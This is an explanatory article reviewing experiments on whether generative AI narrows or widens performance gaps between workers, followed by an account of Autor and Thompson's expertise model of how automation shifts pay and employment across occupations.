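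Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. In their chats, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, which may help explain this result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool picked up the best agents' tacit knowledge and passed it on to the others.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it completed 12% more and worked 25% faster. Gains were about 43% for consultants whose initial performance was in the bottom half and 17% for those in the top half. But on work beyond GPT-4's abilities, using it could make the consultants' answers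 worse.

Early experiments with programmers showed a similar pattern. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

### Gaps between people with different schooling

These trials compared people in the same occupation, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. To study a wider range of abilities, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. One group had finished at most half of a degree after high school, and the other had finished more. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, such as one at a cafeteria, and had to diagnose it from a short report and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built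 on GPT-4.1.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On a bell curve, this gap puts the average member of the more educated group ahead of about 71% of the less educated group.) With AI, the gap was 0.14. Scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated one, so less educated people with AI scored on average about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it.

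The more and less educated groups used the assistant about equally often. The more educated gave it more detailed instructions, and 60% of them pasted its answer in whole, compared with 70% of the less educated. These differences may explain why a small gap remained.

Participants then had to explain the cause of the problem without the assistant. The gap between the education groups returned, at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 among people who had never had AI. People who relied heavily on AI and finished quickly had submitted excellent answers but did poorly on these questions, while those who relied on it just as heavily but took longer did much better. The test came minutes after the task, so it measures whether people understood what they had submitted and provides little evidence about lasting skill.

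### A large trial in which the best workers got worse

In January and February 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested an assistant based on its Qwen models. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the company randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, all in their first year. It suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each customer's problem, and agents could send, edit or ignore them.

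Average effects were small. Chats were 1% shorter, and ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers returned with the same problem just as often, probably because the assistant gave agents no new powers to fix it.

Ni and colleagues then split agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. The weakest fifth gained 0.81 points and the strongest fifth lost 0.28. Customers of the strongest agents also came back slightly more often. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent 27% more time away from each chat, often starting work on another one. Their replies slowed after the stage where the assistant was meant to help.

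The split by fifths probably exaggerates the narrowing. A month's ratings partly reflect luck, so even without AI, the lowest-rated agents should recover somewhat and the highest-rated should slip. The estimated gain for the weakest fifth is almost identical to the raw rise in their ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. Either the weakest agents without AI did not recover at all, which would be surprising, or the estimate counts ordinary recovery as an effect of AI. The evidence on slower replies suggests some of the loss at the top is real, but its size is uncertain.

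### What happens as models improve

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no model. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12% faster and their work got better grades. The gains were four times larger for lower-skilled translators. If that held generally, better models would keep narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

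A second trial complicates this. Merali (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. The main results do not split people by initial skill, but they show what people added to the AI at each level of quality. On analytical and writing tasks, expert graders gave these marks out of 7:

| | AI alone | Person with AI |
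|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

People scored higher than weak models did alone, but lower than strong models did alone. Any grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30, so people with the strongest models would usually have earned more by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. Merali concludes that users made good answers worse. Another possibility is that many users gave the AI less information than Merali did when testing it alone, and so never saw such good answers.

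An average of 4.3 at every level of AI quality doesn't fit any of the hierarchy models, in which adding a person to an AI never lowers the quality of the result. But it is consistent with Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Merali's trial suggests that as models improve, a worker's advantage may come to depend on knowing when not to change the AI's answer.

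### Trials in which stronger people gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving a randomly chosen group a business adviser built on GPT-4. They found that the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit on average, but that owners who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who were doing well may have done over 15% better.

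Both groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The tool widened the gap between them because they differed in judgment.

In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) randomly gave students generative AI to help them prepare for one-on-one debates. The trial lasted three days and involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics and business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*. High-ability students gained significantly more than the others. A debater can't paste an answer into a live argument, so the AI's material helped only students who understood it well enough to defend it.

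Skill at using AI matters as well as schooling and ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The best predictor of who gained most was skill at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict it. People who lacked this skill gained little or even lost. Giving participants concept maps made results less uneven, so firms may be able to reduce the gap by standardising how staff use AI.

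Evidence on programmers now conflicts. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied more than 160,000 developers and found that experienced developers gained from AI, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. Cui and colleagues found the opposite. Cui's trials assigned the tool at random, whereas Daniotti's developers chose whether to use it, so Daniotti's result could partly reflect who adopts AI and what they use it for. However, Daniotti's study covers far more kinds of work than trials at a few companies.

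Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether weaker or stronger workers gain more. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies of programming and reports an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). Effects were larger in controlled experiments than in companies and open-source projects. Early trials in which beginners gained a lot on short, set tasks may therefore overstate the gains in ordinary work.

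### Agents that act

Trials of AI that can do the work itself are few, and their results vary.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes an early 2025 trial by METR in which AI slowed down experienced programmers working on code they knew well. They had the least to gain because they had already found efficient ways to do the work. Coding agents have improved a lot since then.

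In a more recent industry test, robotics engineers worked with and without a coding agent on two separate days. According to *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), the agent did not help them complete more tasks, work faster or write code that worked better. Code quality was lower with the agent, but many of the engineers had little experience with agents, and the difference shrank by the second day. This suggests that part of the problem was learning to use the tool, although the gap in how well the code worked mostly remained.

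*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent built for one narrow job: helping administrators set the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators were faster and 48% more accurate with the agent, and their prior experience made no difference on most measures.

These experiments are not a good test of the hierarchy model, in which experts gain by supporting several agents at once. A trial in which everyone gets the same tasks measures how well each person does them with an agent, but not how many more projects an expert could run.

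### What separates the two sets of results

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction means working out what is likely to happen or which answer is likely to be right, and judgment means deciding how much each possible mistake would matter. AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers if the stronger ones predict better, as in customer support, but widens it if they have better judgment.

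Their main example of the second case was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, in which AI raised the output of the top tenth of materials scientists by 81% and did little for the weaker ones. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, so it should not count as evidence. The Kenyan trial still supports the same idea, since the owners received similar advice but used it differently.

A related explanation, given in the research review *AI and jobs* (2025), is that weaker workers gain on well-defined tasks and stronger workers on complex, open-ended ones. The review attributes much of the narrowing of the performance gap in simple writing tasks to people submitting AI output with little or no change.

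AI does not always help stronger people more on open-ended tasks. In *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues gave students at a Danish business school generative AI in timed exams with open-ended questions. Weak students improved, but strong ones did worse, apparently because they had to combine their own ideas with a lot of new material. One likely difference between exams and business is that a plausible paragraph can earn a weak student some marks, whereas a plausible but bad business decision loses money.

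In Benzell and Myers's (2026) model, whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more depends on whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the others. Cruces and colleagues cite the model as a way to reconcile the evidence. As an invented example, suppose a job consists of drafting and judging, and each person scores 8 on the parts they are good at and 4 on the rest. AI scores 7 on both parts, and people use it wherever it scores higher than they do. The table shows their total scores.

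| What AI can do | Good at both | Good at judging only | Good at drafting only | Good at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Drafting | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Drafting and judging | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

If every worker is good at both drafting and judging or good at neither, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 8 to 5 to 2 as AI improves. If every worker is instead either a good drafter or a good judge, the two groups start out equal, the judges move ahead by 3 when AI learns to draft, and the gap closes again when AI learns to judge. A trial run at one moment could therefore correctly find either that AI narrows the gap or that it widens it.

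The example leaves out the possibility that AI makes people perform worse, as it did with struggling business owners in Kenya. That result is a problem for Ide and Talamàs's advice-only model, in which bad advice never misleads anyone. The early trials also support the model less than Ide and Talamàs suggest, because the AI often did the work instead of advising. In Noy and Zhang's trial, it produced nearly all of the work, and in Argentina, 64% of those who used the assistant pasted in its whole answer. The Kenyan adviser was closer to advice-only AI, since it couldn't run a shop, and the weakest owners did worse with it.

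Xu and colleagues' model, in which someone has to know enough to check the AI's answers, fits the Kenyan result better, because a struggling owner had no senior colleague to check them. It also fits the result for experienced programmers, who can tell whether code is sound. The customer support result fits both that model and the advice-only one, since the tool contained more knowledge than a new agent had and its worst answers were easy to fix. No model described so far accounts for the strongest agents at Alibaba, whose work got worse, apparently because the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

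### Why a smaller gap in output may not mean a smaller gap in pay

All these trials measure performance with the rest of the economy held fixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data do not show wages, labour demand or whom the firm hired. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour and the number of customer problems stays the same, the firm needs about 13% fewer hours of work. Weaker agents may now perform nearly as well as stronger ones, but any agent who loses the job no longer earns a wage from it.

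The price of the work is also fixed. In Merali's 2025 trial, people who did acceptable work earned $0.69 a minute in base pay without AI and $1.24 with it, because they finished sooner and each task still paid $15. If every consultant sped up like this, clients would expect to pay less per report, and a 44% fall in the price would wipe out the gain.

The Argentine experiment shows that differences in performance between groups need not affect their average pay at all. For simplicity and fairness, the researchers ranked participants only against others with the same level of schooling and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received 25,000 pesos in gift cards, the middle third half as much and the bottom third nothing. AI closed three quarters of the gap in scores between schooling levels, but average pay was the same in every group by design. Employers don't pay people this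 way, nor do they pay in proportion to test scores.

In a labour market, pay depends on whom the workers helped by AI compete with. Autor works this out in a version of the task model with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers. AI helps the middle group most on easier tasks, so they take over work mainly from the low-skilled. The table illustrates this with ten workers in each group. Each group earns a share of output equal to its share of tasks, and AI raises total output from 100 to 110.

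| Skill | Share of tasks before | Pay each before | Share of tasks after | Pay each after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 2.00 | 14% | 1.54 |
| Middle | 30% | 3.00 | 36% | 3.96 |
| High | 50% | 5.00 | 50% | 5.50 |

The high-skilled used to earn 67% more than the middle group and now earn 39% more. A trial that compared only those two groups would correctly find that AI narrows the performance gap between them. But the high-skilled now earn 3.6 times as much as the low-skilled, up from 2.5 times, and the low-skilled are worse off than before.

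Autor gets the opposite result from an assignment model, in which each position needs one person and workers can't split its tasks among themselves. If AI makes the next-best people nearly as good as the best, the best become less scarce and their pay falls. Total output rises in both models. A trial that gives every participant the same assignment can't show which model applies, because that depends on how an industry divides up its work. It also can't show how many new people would enter an occupation once AI made it easier to do.

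In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger objects to reading the trials as evidence about inequality, mainly because they give every worker the same task. At a law firm, a junior associate drafts memos, while a partner mostly manages clients and plans strategy. If both draft a memo with AI, the associate may catch up with the partner. But because drafting memos is the associate's job, AI can make the associate a better writer and still give the firm less reason to employ associates.

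## Which tasks of a job are automated: the expertise model

Whether a tool makes a worker more valuable depends partly on what it leaves the worker to do. In 1980, American accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Much of both jobs followed fixed rules, and computers took over a lot of that work during the next four decades. Autor and Thompson, who set out their expertise model in a 2025 paper, show that the two jobs nevertheless moved in opposite directions.

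| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. Over the same period, real pay across US occupations rose by about 20% and employment by about 49%. Accounting clerks' pay grew faster than other workers' pay, while inventory clerks' pay fell behind.

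Economists' usual tools would have predicted similar outcomes for the two jobs. If employers pay one price for a given skill, a fall in demand for rule-following should hurt everyone who sells it. In the task model, both groups lose tasks to machines, so both should gain or lose similarly. The jobs would also have ranked as similarly exposed by the number of tasks that computers could do.

How many people can do a job after automation depends on which tasks remain. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with problems that take specialised knowledge, such as complex reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work. Handheld scanners and inventory software took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part of an inventory clerk's job. That left mainly counting and stocking, which more people could do.

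### How the model works

The model has three kinds of task. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, need a person but no training. Expert tasks need training, and the model ranks them by difficulty from 0 to 1. Automated tasks are expert tasks that machines can now do. They include every expert task up to a certain difficulty, called the automation frontier, which rises over time.

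People also differ in expertise on the scale from 0 to 1. As in the knowledge hierarchies, someone at 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it.

A job's rank is that of its hardest task. A job at 0.6 includes all the expert tasks from 0 to 0.6 and some generic ones, and jobs of higher rank have fewer generic tasks. In the paper's illustration, the job at 0.6 is half expert and half generic before automation. If the automation frontier is at 0.3, machines do the expert tasks below 0.3, which make up a quarter of the job, and the worker does the rest.

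Because tasks are bundled, the worker must do everything that machines cannot. A person with expertise 0.5 therefore produces nothing in a job that requires 0.6, even though they could do most of its tasks.

A person with expertise 0.9 would produce as much in a job that requires 0.6 as a person with expertise 0.6. Pay therefore depends on the job, and people earn nothing extra for expertise the job doesn't require. People take the hardest job they qualify for because it pays the most. Those whose expertise is below the frontier take jobs in which only generic tasks remain, and all such jobs pay the same.

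### What happens when the frontier rises

The table gives the model's solution for the values Autor and Thompson use in their charts, with the frontier first at 0.3 and then at 0.5. A job's employment is 1.00 before the frontier reaches it.

| Rank of job | Pay, frontier at 0.3 | Pay, frontier at 0.5 | Employment, frontier at 0.3 | Employment, frontier at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.81 | 2.31 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
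| 0.4 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 2.60 | 3.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.81 | 4.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pay in the jobs at 0.6 and 0.8 rises by more than 40%. Machines do more of the easy tasks in these jobs, so workers spend more time on the tasks that few people can do. Nobody new can enter these jobs, because the hardest task in each still needs a person.

Pay in the job at 0.4 rises as the frontier approaches 0.4, for the same reason as in the jobs above it. When the frontier passes 0.4, the job no longer needs any expertise, and people from easier jobs move in until it pays the same as those jobs. Its pay drops by roughly 30% at that point, then recovers slowly as the economy grows. The job at 0.2 went through this earlier, and people are now leaving it for newer generic jobs where machines make them more productive.

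Output rises by two thirds, but people at 0.4 earn 6% less. In the model, automation always raises output and makes someone worse off.

In this example, machine owners' share of output rises from 24% to 40%, partly because the model fixes the number of machines. Autor and Thompson note in their lecture that if firms could always add more machines, all the gains would eventually go to workers.

The model differs from the clerks' story in two ways. First, employment in the more expert jobs falls in the table only relative to the jobs that have just opened up, so the model's prediction about accounting clerks concerns their share of the workforce, not their number. Second, machines learn the easiest expert tasks first, so a job can lose its hardest task only after losing all its other expert tasks. Autor and Thompson say the general approach allows any order, but they solve the model only for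 this one. They therefore test predictions that the model suggests, rather than estimating the model itself.

### Which tasks, and how many

Suppose a job has four tasks with difficulty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, for an average of 3. If software takes over the easiest task, the average rises to 3.67. If it takes over the hardest, the average falls to 2. The job loses a quarter of its tasks in both cases, so an index that counts exposed tasks would give both the same score. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the blogger aleximas similarly criticizes such indexes for assuming that the effect on a job is proportional to the share of its tasks that AI can do, an assumption that is probably wrong for most real jobs.

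Taxi drivers and proofreaders show the contrast outside clerical work. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US grew to about two and a half times its 2000 level by 2018, after navigation and ride-hailing apps had made it easy to drive in an unfamiliar city. Their pay rose by 16% between 1980 and 2018, compared with 20% for other occupations. Over the same period, the number of proofreaders fell by 60% and their pay rose by 44%. One of the least expert tasks on the 1977 list of proofreaders' tasks was placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board.

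Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems removed most of the thinking from warehouse work while the company hired huge numbers of people. Amazon now plans to have robots do much of the physical work, and the remaining jobs may become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

The number of tasks in a job still matters in this model, because it affects demand for workers. When a job gains tasks, employers want more people and pay them more. A change in the expertise required affects supply, because it changes how many people qualify. Both more tasks and higher expertise requirements should therefore raise pay, but more tasks should raise employment while higher expertise requirements should lower it, so researchers can distinguish the two effects in data on pay and employment.

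### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test these predictions, Autor and Thompson needed an expertise score for thousands of tasks that did not rely on anyone's opinion of which tasks are hard, so they used the words in official job descriptions. People who often discuss the same unusual thing invent a short word for it that outsiders seldom learn. Two economists who meet at a conference will say "elasticity" right away, but on a plane they will use ordinary words until they discover that they share a profession.

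An expert word is therefore rare, and it mostly turns up in one subject. "Pernicious" is rare too, but it appears in law, medicine, journalism and fiction, so it reveals little about the speaker's trade. Autor and Thompson took word scores from a guide for teachers that covers 60,000 samples of text, mostly from school and college reading. The guide's index is:

score = 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4)

Here *U* is how often a word occurs per million words, adjusted for how widely it spreads across subjects. The index is 61.0 for "color" and 30.5 for "luminance", so "color" is about a thousand times as common. Subtracting the index from 100 makes rarer words score higher. A task's expertise is the average score of its words, excluding words such as "the", and a job's expertise is the average over its tasks. The final scale has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, written 1σ, across US workers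 in 1980.

Some words, such as "mop", are rare in books but familiar to everyone. Autor and Thompson corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

The expertise scores track pay fairly well. In 1980, jobs with scores one standard deviation higher paid 16 log points more, and expertise alone accounted for 32% of the differences in pay between occupations. In 2018 the premium was 31 log points and the share was 49%. Part of this reflects schooling. In the paper, controlling for education and broad type of occupation cuts the premium to 7 log points in 1980 and 12 in 2018, although the companion essay for general readers gives it as 16% to 31% after those controls.

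A smaller check used a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. Workers whose descriptions scored one point higher earned 2.3% more on average. Among workers in the same occupation with similar schooling and background, the difference was about 0.6%, barely distinguishable from zero.

Individual scores can be strange. Putting an inspection sticker on a car that has passed its test scores 2.4, while aligning the light masks used to print circuits on computer chips scores 0.7. Dental assistants score as more expert than computer scientists. Managers with higher scores earn less, probably because the descriptions of senior jobs use vague, common words such as "prepare plans". Operating punchcard machines scores 11.3, one of the highest scores listed, perhaps only because the machines are obsolete and the words that describe them are now rare.

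These oddities matter less in comparisons of the same job over time, because a vague description of a manager's job is likely to be vague in both years. But the punchcard problem remains, because a job that stops using old machines with rare names will seem to lose expertise even if the machines were easy to operate.

### Finding the tasks that came and went

The US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 task lists in its successor, the O\*NET database, describe the same work in different words, so a simple text search would find almost no matches between them. Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI language model to turn each task description into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two embeddings measures how similar the tasks are.

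A 1977 task counts as retained if it has a close enough match in 2018 and as removed if it doesn't. A 2018 task without a match in 1977 counts as added. The researchers chose the cut-off distance by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They could classify tasks this way for 303 occupations, which cover nearly all US employment.

The change in expertise from removal is the average score of a job's retained 1977 tasks minus the average of all its 1977 tasks. The change from addition is the average of all its 2018 tasks minus the average of those retained from 1977. Each comparison uses only one catalogue, so the results do not depend on whether the 2018 writers tended to use longer words.

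The matching can still count new equipment as new work. For file clerks, it marks keypunch data entry as removed and computer data entry as added, although a clerk might call them the same task. As a check, Autor and Thompson compared the added tasks with new job titles in a separate census index. Occupations that gained more tasks also gained more new titles, so the measure seems to reflect real change.

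### Results for pay and employment

The table shows how pay and employment changed per decade between 1980 and 2018 in jobs whose expertise or number of tasks grew. The first two rows compare jobs in the same broad group, such as clerical work or transport, and account for changes in expertise and number of tasks together. The last two rows show how much of the variation between jobs each measure explains on its own.

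| | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise up by 0.1σ | +1.8 log points | −5.1 log points |
| Number of tasks up by 10% | +3.3 log points | +14.3 log points |
| Variation explained by expertise alone | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Variation explained by number of tasks alone | 8.1% | 13.4% |

All four estimates have the sign the model predicts, and chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The employment result is more telling, because most theories would predict that jobs that become more skilled and better paid also grow relative to other jobs, but here they shrink.

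The effects are modest for a typical job because expertise changes slowly. In Autor and Thompson's charts, most jobs gain or lose less than 0.3σ of expertise per decade. Pay in a job that gained 0.3σ per decade would rise by about 5 log points per decade, or roughly 20 over the whole period. That is a meaningful raise, but far smaller than one might expect from the contrast between the two kinds of clerk.

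On their own, changes in expertise explain only 2% to 4% of the variation in how pay changed, less than a simple count of tasks gained and lost explains. The model could still be right, because trade, unions, schooling and much else also affect pay, and errors in the word scores would hide part of any true effect. But knowing how a job's expertise changed would have been little help in guessing what happened to its pay. The clerks illustrate the pattern well, but most jobs fit it much more loosely.

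The model also predicts that a change in a job's expertise has the same effect whether it comes from losing tasks or gaining new ones. The data on pay fit this prediction, since pay did better both in jobs that lost easy tasks and in jobs that gained hard ones, and the two effects are statistically indistinguishable. The evidence on employment comes almost entirely from lost tasks. The estimate for added tasks has the predicted sign but is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

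As in the study of French manufacturers, an occupation's average pay may fall because lower-paid people joined it, even if nobody's pay was cut. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the effect of new entrants from that of pay cuts and found signs of both, but their data were not precise enough to show how much each contributed. The model allows for both, but the difference matters a great deal to people already in the occupation.

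### The test with routine tasks

These comparisons do not show what caused what. Employers might, for example, add expert tasks to jobs that are already attracting better-paid people. To get closer to a causal estimate, Autor and Thompson used routine tasks that follow explicit rules, the one kind that computers clearly removed.

Economists have known since the 2000s that employment in routine jobs fell as computers spread, but pay in those jobs did not fall consistently. The expertise model's explanation is that routine tasks were the hard part of some jobs and the easy part of others.

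GPT-4.1 classified every task as routine, abstract or manual, and the researchers agreed with it on 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Routine tasks made up 50% of the 1977 list and 32% of the 2018 list. They accounted for 66% of the tasks dropped between the two lists and 17% of those added.

The researchers then calculated how each job's average expertise would change if all its 1977 routine tasks were removed. It would rise by about 2σ for accounting clerks and fall by about 2σ for payroll clerks, who earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980. This prediction uses only the 1977 task list, so employers' later decisions cannot have affected it.

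Jobs predicted to gain expertise did become more expert, and their pay grew faster. The reverse held for jobs predicted to lose expertise, and the relationship was about equally strong for gains and losses. Jobs that stood to lose more tasks also had slower pay growth, as the task model predicts, whatever happened to their expertise.

The pay effect is puzzlingly large. A predicted expertise gain of 1σ went with an actual gain of only about 0.04σ, but with 5 log points of extra pay growth. If the predicted gain affected pay only through actual expertise, each 1σ of actual expertise would be worth about 136 log points of pay, almost eight times the direct estimate. One possible reason is that the measure of actual change contains so much error that the direct estimate is far too low. Another is that the difficulty of a job's routine tasks affected pay in other ways. For instance, factory jobs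 in which routine work was the main skill also faced import competition, and comparing jobs within broad groups may not fully remove its effect.

The employment result is weaker. Across all 300 jobs in this test, predicted expertise had no detectable effect on employment. A strong negative effect appears only after excluding four occupations that lost nearly all their jobs: telephone operators, office machine operators, some textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators.

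Autor and Thompson justify dropping the four occupations on the grounds that the model assumes every job includes some generic tasks that machines cannot do, and these jobs seem to have had hardly any. That is a fair reason to say the model does not apply to them. But Autor and Thompson identified the four by their unusually large falls in employment, which is the outcome they were trying to explain. The exclusion also limits the theory to jobs that change, so it cannot describe jobs that machines take over entirely.

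### Too few qualified clerks, or too little work?

In the model, accounting clerks become a smaller share of the workforce because fewer people can do the job. A simpler explanation is that software made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

Suppose software doubles what a clerk can do in an hour and the price of bookkeeping halves. If firms respond by buying three times as much bookkeeping, they need 50% more clerks. If they buy only 50% more, they need 25% fewer. Economists call demand elastic in the first case and inelastic in the second. The model assumes that demand for every job's output is elastic, which rules out inelastic demand as an explanation for falling employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible alternative.

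The best argument against saturation is that clerks' employment fell while their pay rose almost twice as fast as the average. If firms had just needed less bookkeeping, one would expect pay to have lagged too. A shortage of qualified people explains both changes. Saturation could explain both only if firms kept their best clerks and let the others go, which would raise clerks' average pay without anyone getting a raise. The study cannot rule this out because it cannot fully separate changes in pay from changes in who holds the job.

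A similar question applies to inventory clerks, whose numbers may have grown mainly because online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse work. Higher demand alone would not explain why their pay fell, so the job probably also became easier, which lowered pay. Data on how long vacancies stay open would help to settle both cases. Firms should have struggled to fill accounting clerk posts if qualified clerks were scarce, but should have advertised few posts if there was little work for them.

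The model also leaves out the difficulty of changing jobs. *AI and jobs* criticises task models for assuming that people who lose work to machines move smoothly into other jobs, perhaps at lower pay. The same objection applies to the expertise model because everyone in it always has a job.

### From computers to AI

The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive" and say in their lecture that the paper "predicts the past". They leave forecasts for generative AI to newer models that build on the same idea.

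Using the model for AI requires knowing which tasks AI will remove. For computers, whether a task was routine was a good guide, and researchers could confirm this afterwards by comparing two catalogues 41 years apart. For AI, researchers have exposure indexes, which show what AI could do but not which tasks employers will stop giving to people. AI may also take over tasks in a different order. Computers often removed supporting work from professional jobs, whereas AI can already write code and suggest diagnoses, which are among the most expert tasks in some jobs.

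In an essay, Autor and Thompson apply the model to software engineers. For senior engineers, AI does relatively simple work, such as standard code and routine debugging, so they can spend more time on design and their pay should rise. For juniors, writing working code was the expert part of the job, so the model predicts lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, as people with less technical skill can do the work.

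*Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (King's College London, 2026) reports early evidence on pay from Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey's analysis of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release. Pay rose in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a personnel specialist's paperwork, and fell in jobs where it could do the specialised ones, as it did for junior software engineers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the rise as slight over the two and a half years after the release.

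That matches the model's prediction for pay, although the study measures which tasks AI could do, not which ones workers stopped doing. The employment prediction has less support so far. Advertisements for highly exposed jobs fell by 6.1% on average, and firms that adopt AI seem to hire fewer beginners, although the model allows more jobs for them. Saturated demand could explain this. New entrants may also need more than a few years to arrive, since the clerks' figures cover almost four decades.

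## When AI lets more people do a skilled job

A technology that makes a job easier hurts the people who already hold it but helps those who can now get it. In a 2024 essay on the middle class, Autor focuses on the people who could enter such jobs. He proposes that people without elite training could use AI to do part of the work of doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors.

Computers raised the value of expert judgment, but AI can supply some of that judgment. Autor argues that if more people could make decisions that only top experts make today, there would be more good jobs in the middle of the pay scale, and health care, education and legal help would get cheaper. He calls this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

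Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, predates AI. In the US, nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic records helped, but Autor mainly credits new training programmes, certification and a hard fight with the doctors' lobby over the law. So a tool that enables someone to do a job is not enough if the law forbids it. Nurse practitioners are also highly educated, and Autor gives no figures for how their arrival affected doctors' pay.

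Autor does not expect AI to turn untrained people into experts. A video on replacing a fuse box is useful to someone who knows how to handle high voltages, but dangerous to an amateur whose fuse box differs from the one in the video. Even trained workers may not use AI well. Autor cites an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, although its predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two thirds of the radiologists. They often overrode the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

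The proposal also depends on AI remaining an adviser and not making the diagnosis alone.

### Why easier entry can cut pay

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate expertise leveling with the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. Before it, one person drew blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can do all of this in seconds. This makes the technician more valuable, but the people who used to do the work lose some of their scarcity value unless they can move to harder tasks, as a doctor can by taking more complex cases.

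New ride-hailing drivers now vastly outnumber the taxi drivers whose knowledge of the streets lost its value, so whether the technology was good for drivers depends on which group one considers.

Easier entry rarely comes alone, because a tool that helps beginners usually also makes everyone in the job more productive. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model the two effects together. Every job has an entry requirement, and only people with enough expertise can take it. People choose among the jobs open to them, mostly by pay but partly by personal taste, so some well-qualified people stay in easier jobs. Pay in a job is:

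*w* = *B* × *A*^(1−1/ε) × *L*^(−1/ε)

Here *A* is output per worker, *L* is the number of people in the job, and *B* stands for everything else that affects demand for it. The elasticity ε measures how readily customers switch to work that becomes cheaper. If ε is 5, customers buy about 5% more of a job's output when its price falls by 1% relative to other prices.

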